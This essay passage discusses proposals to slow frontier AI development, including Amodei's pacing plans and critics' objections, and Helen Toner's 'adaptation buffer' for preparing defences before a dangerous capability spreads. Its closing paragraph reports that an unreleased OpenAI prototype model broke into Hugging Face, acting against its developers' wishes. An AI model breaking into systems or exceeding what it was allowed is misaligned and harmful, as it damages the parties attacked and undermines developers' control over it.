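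### Slowing the hazard instead

Governments and companies could also slow AI development to give countermeasures time to catch up. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not call for one yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted only the option of a pause.

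They want the government involved because a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this with the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together. A binding agreement solves the problem only if each side can check that the other is keeping it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also spoke of pacing development so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities.

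In September, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: placing outside evaluators in each company with the same access as employees, joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and an agreement with authoritarian governments such as China's. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that current models are capable enough to study, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

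In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further and proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. The law might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. The company has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

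The leading model changes about every 49 days, so by a rough calculation the lead would change about 20 times during a delay as long as Tesla's Autopilot recall. If every developer waited 14 days and this lengthened the interval between changes by the same amount, the lead would change about 15 times. A 90-day wait would reduce that to about seven. Waiting would have at most this much effect, because companies can do other work while they wait, and one company's wait does little to slow the rest.

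The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, calling AI companies' concerns "a hoax" and saying that whoever wins AI wins. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown, though slower development could also reduce its chip sales. The most specific objections came from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said that companies worried about their unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission, that new rules would protect established companies from newer rivals, and that the companies were partly trying to avoid lawsuits over damage their products cause.

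Sacks is right that companies can hold back their own models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but this doesn't protect anyone from a rival's model. His point about lawsuits is weaker against Amodei's proposal than against some others. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Whether the law would disadvantage newer rivals depends on how it is drafted, but testing and audits cost a small company a larger share of its income. Anthropic's own commercial interests are a good reason to read its proposals closely.

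Other critics think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Zvi doubts that audits will have any force unless somebody can act on a bad result, and says companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. China's reaction does not suggest that a joint agreement is close. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called the September proposal a "Cold War playbook".

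Outside Anthropic, the November proposals were received coolly in Washington, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The politics may change in January, when Democrats take over both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But neither majority is large enough to override a veto. Amodei has argued that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take too long, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

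### Using the months before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes preparing for a dangerous AI capability before most people can use it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments can't restrict such a capability for long. The first model that could help a novice hack a power grid may be extremely expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly, and a good home computer may be able to run an equivalent within a few years. Keeping it from everyone would require ever more intrusive surveillance.

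She calls the time between a clear forecast of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She suggests using it, for example, to build the newest models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help operators of power and water systems prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. It presents adaptation as a complement to controls on who can develop and use AI, which become less practical as the number of developers grows.

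Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer: forecasting a capability earlier and delaying its spread, for instance by not publishing a new model's parameters at once. A countermeasure is ready in time if it can be put in place between the forecast and the capability's spread. Open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a capability spreads about 120 days after the first model has it. For one flaw in Cisco's network equipment, the median time to patch a machine was 232 days. At that pace, the forecast would have to come about 112 days before the first model for even half the machines to be ready in time.

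Anthropic's Project Glasswing already uses the buffer by giving defenders early access. Most of the other measures Toner lists take longer than four months, so they depend on good forecasts. She accepts that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive at once.

She also applies the idea only to people who misuse AI, and is much less hopeful about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. Hugging Face had no adaptation buffer. One of the models that broke into it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.
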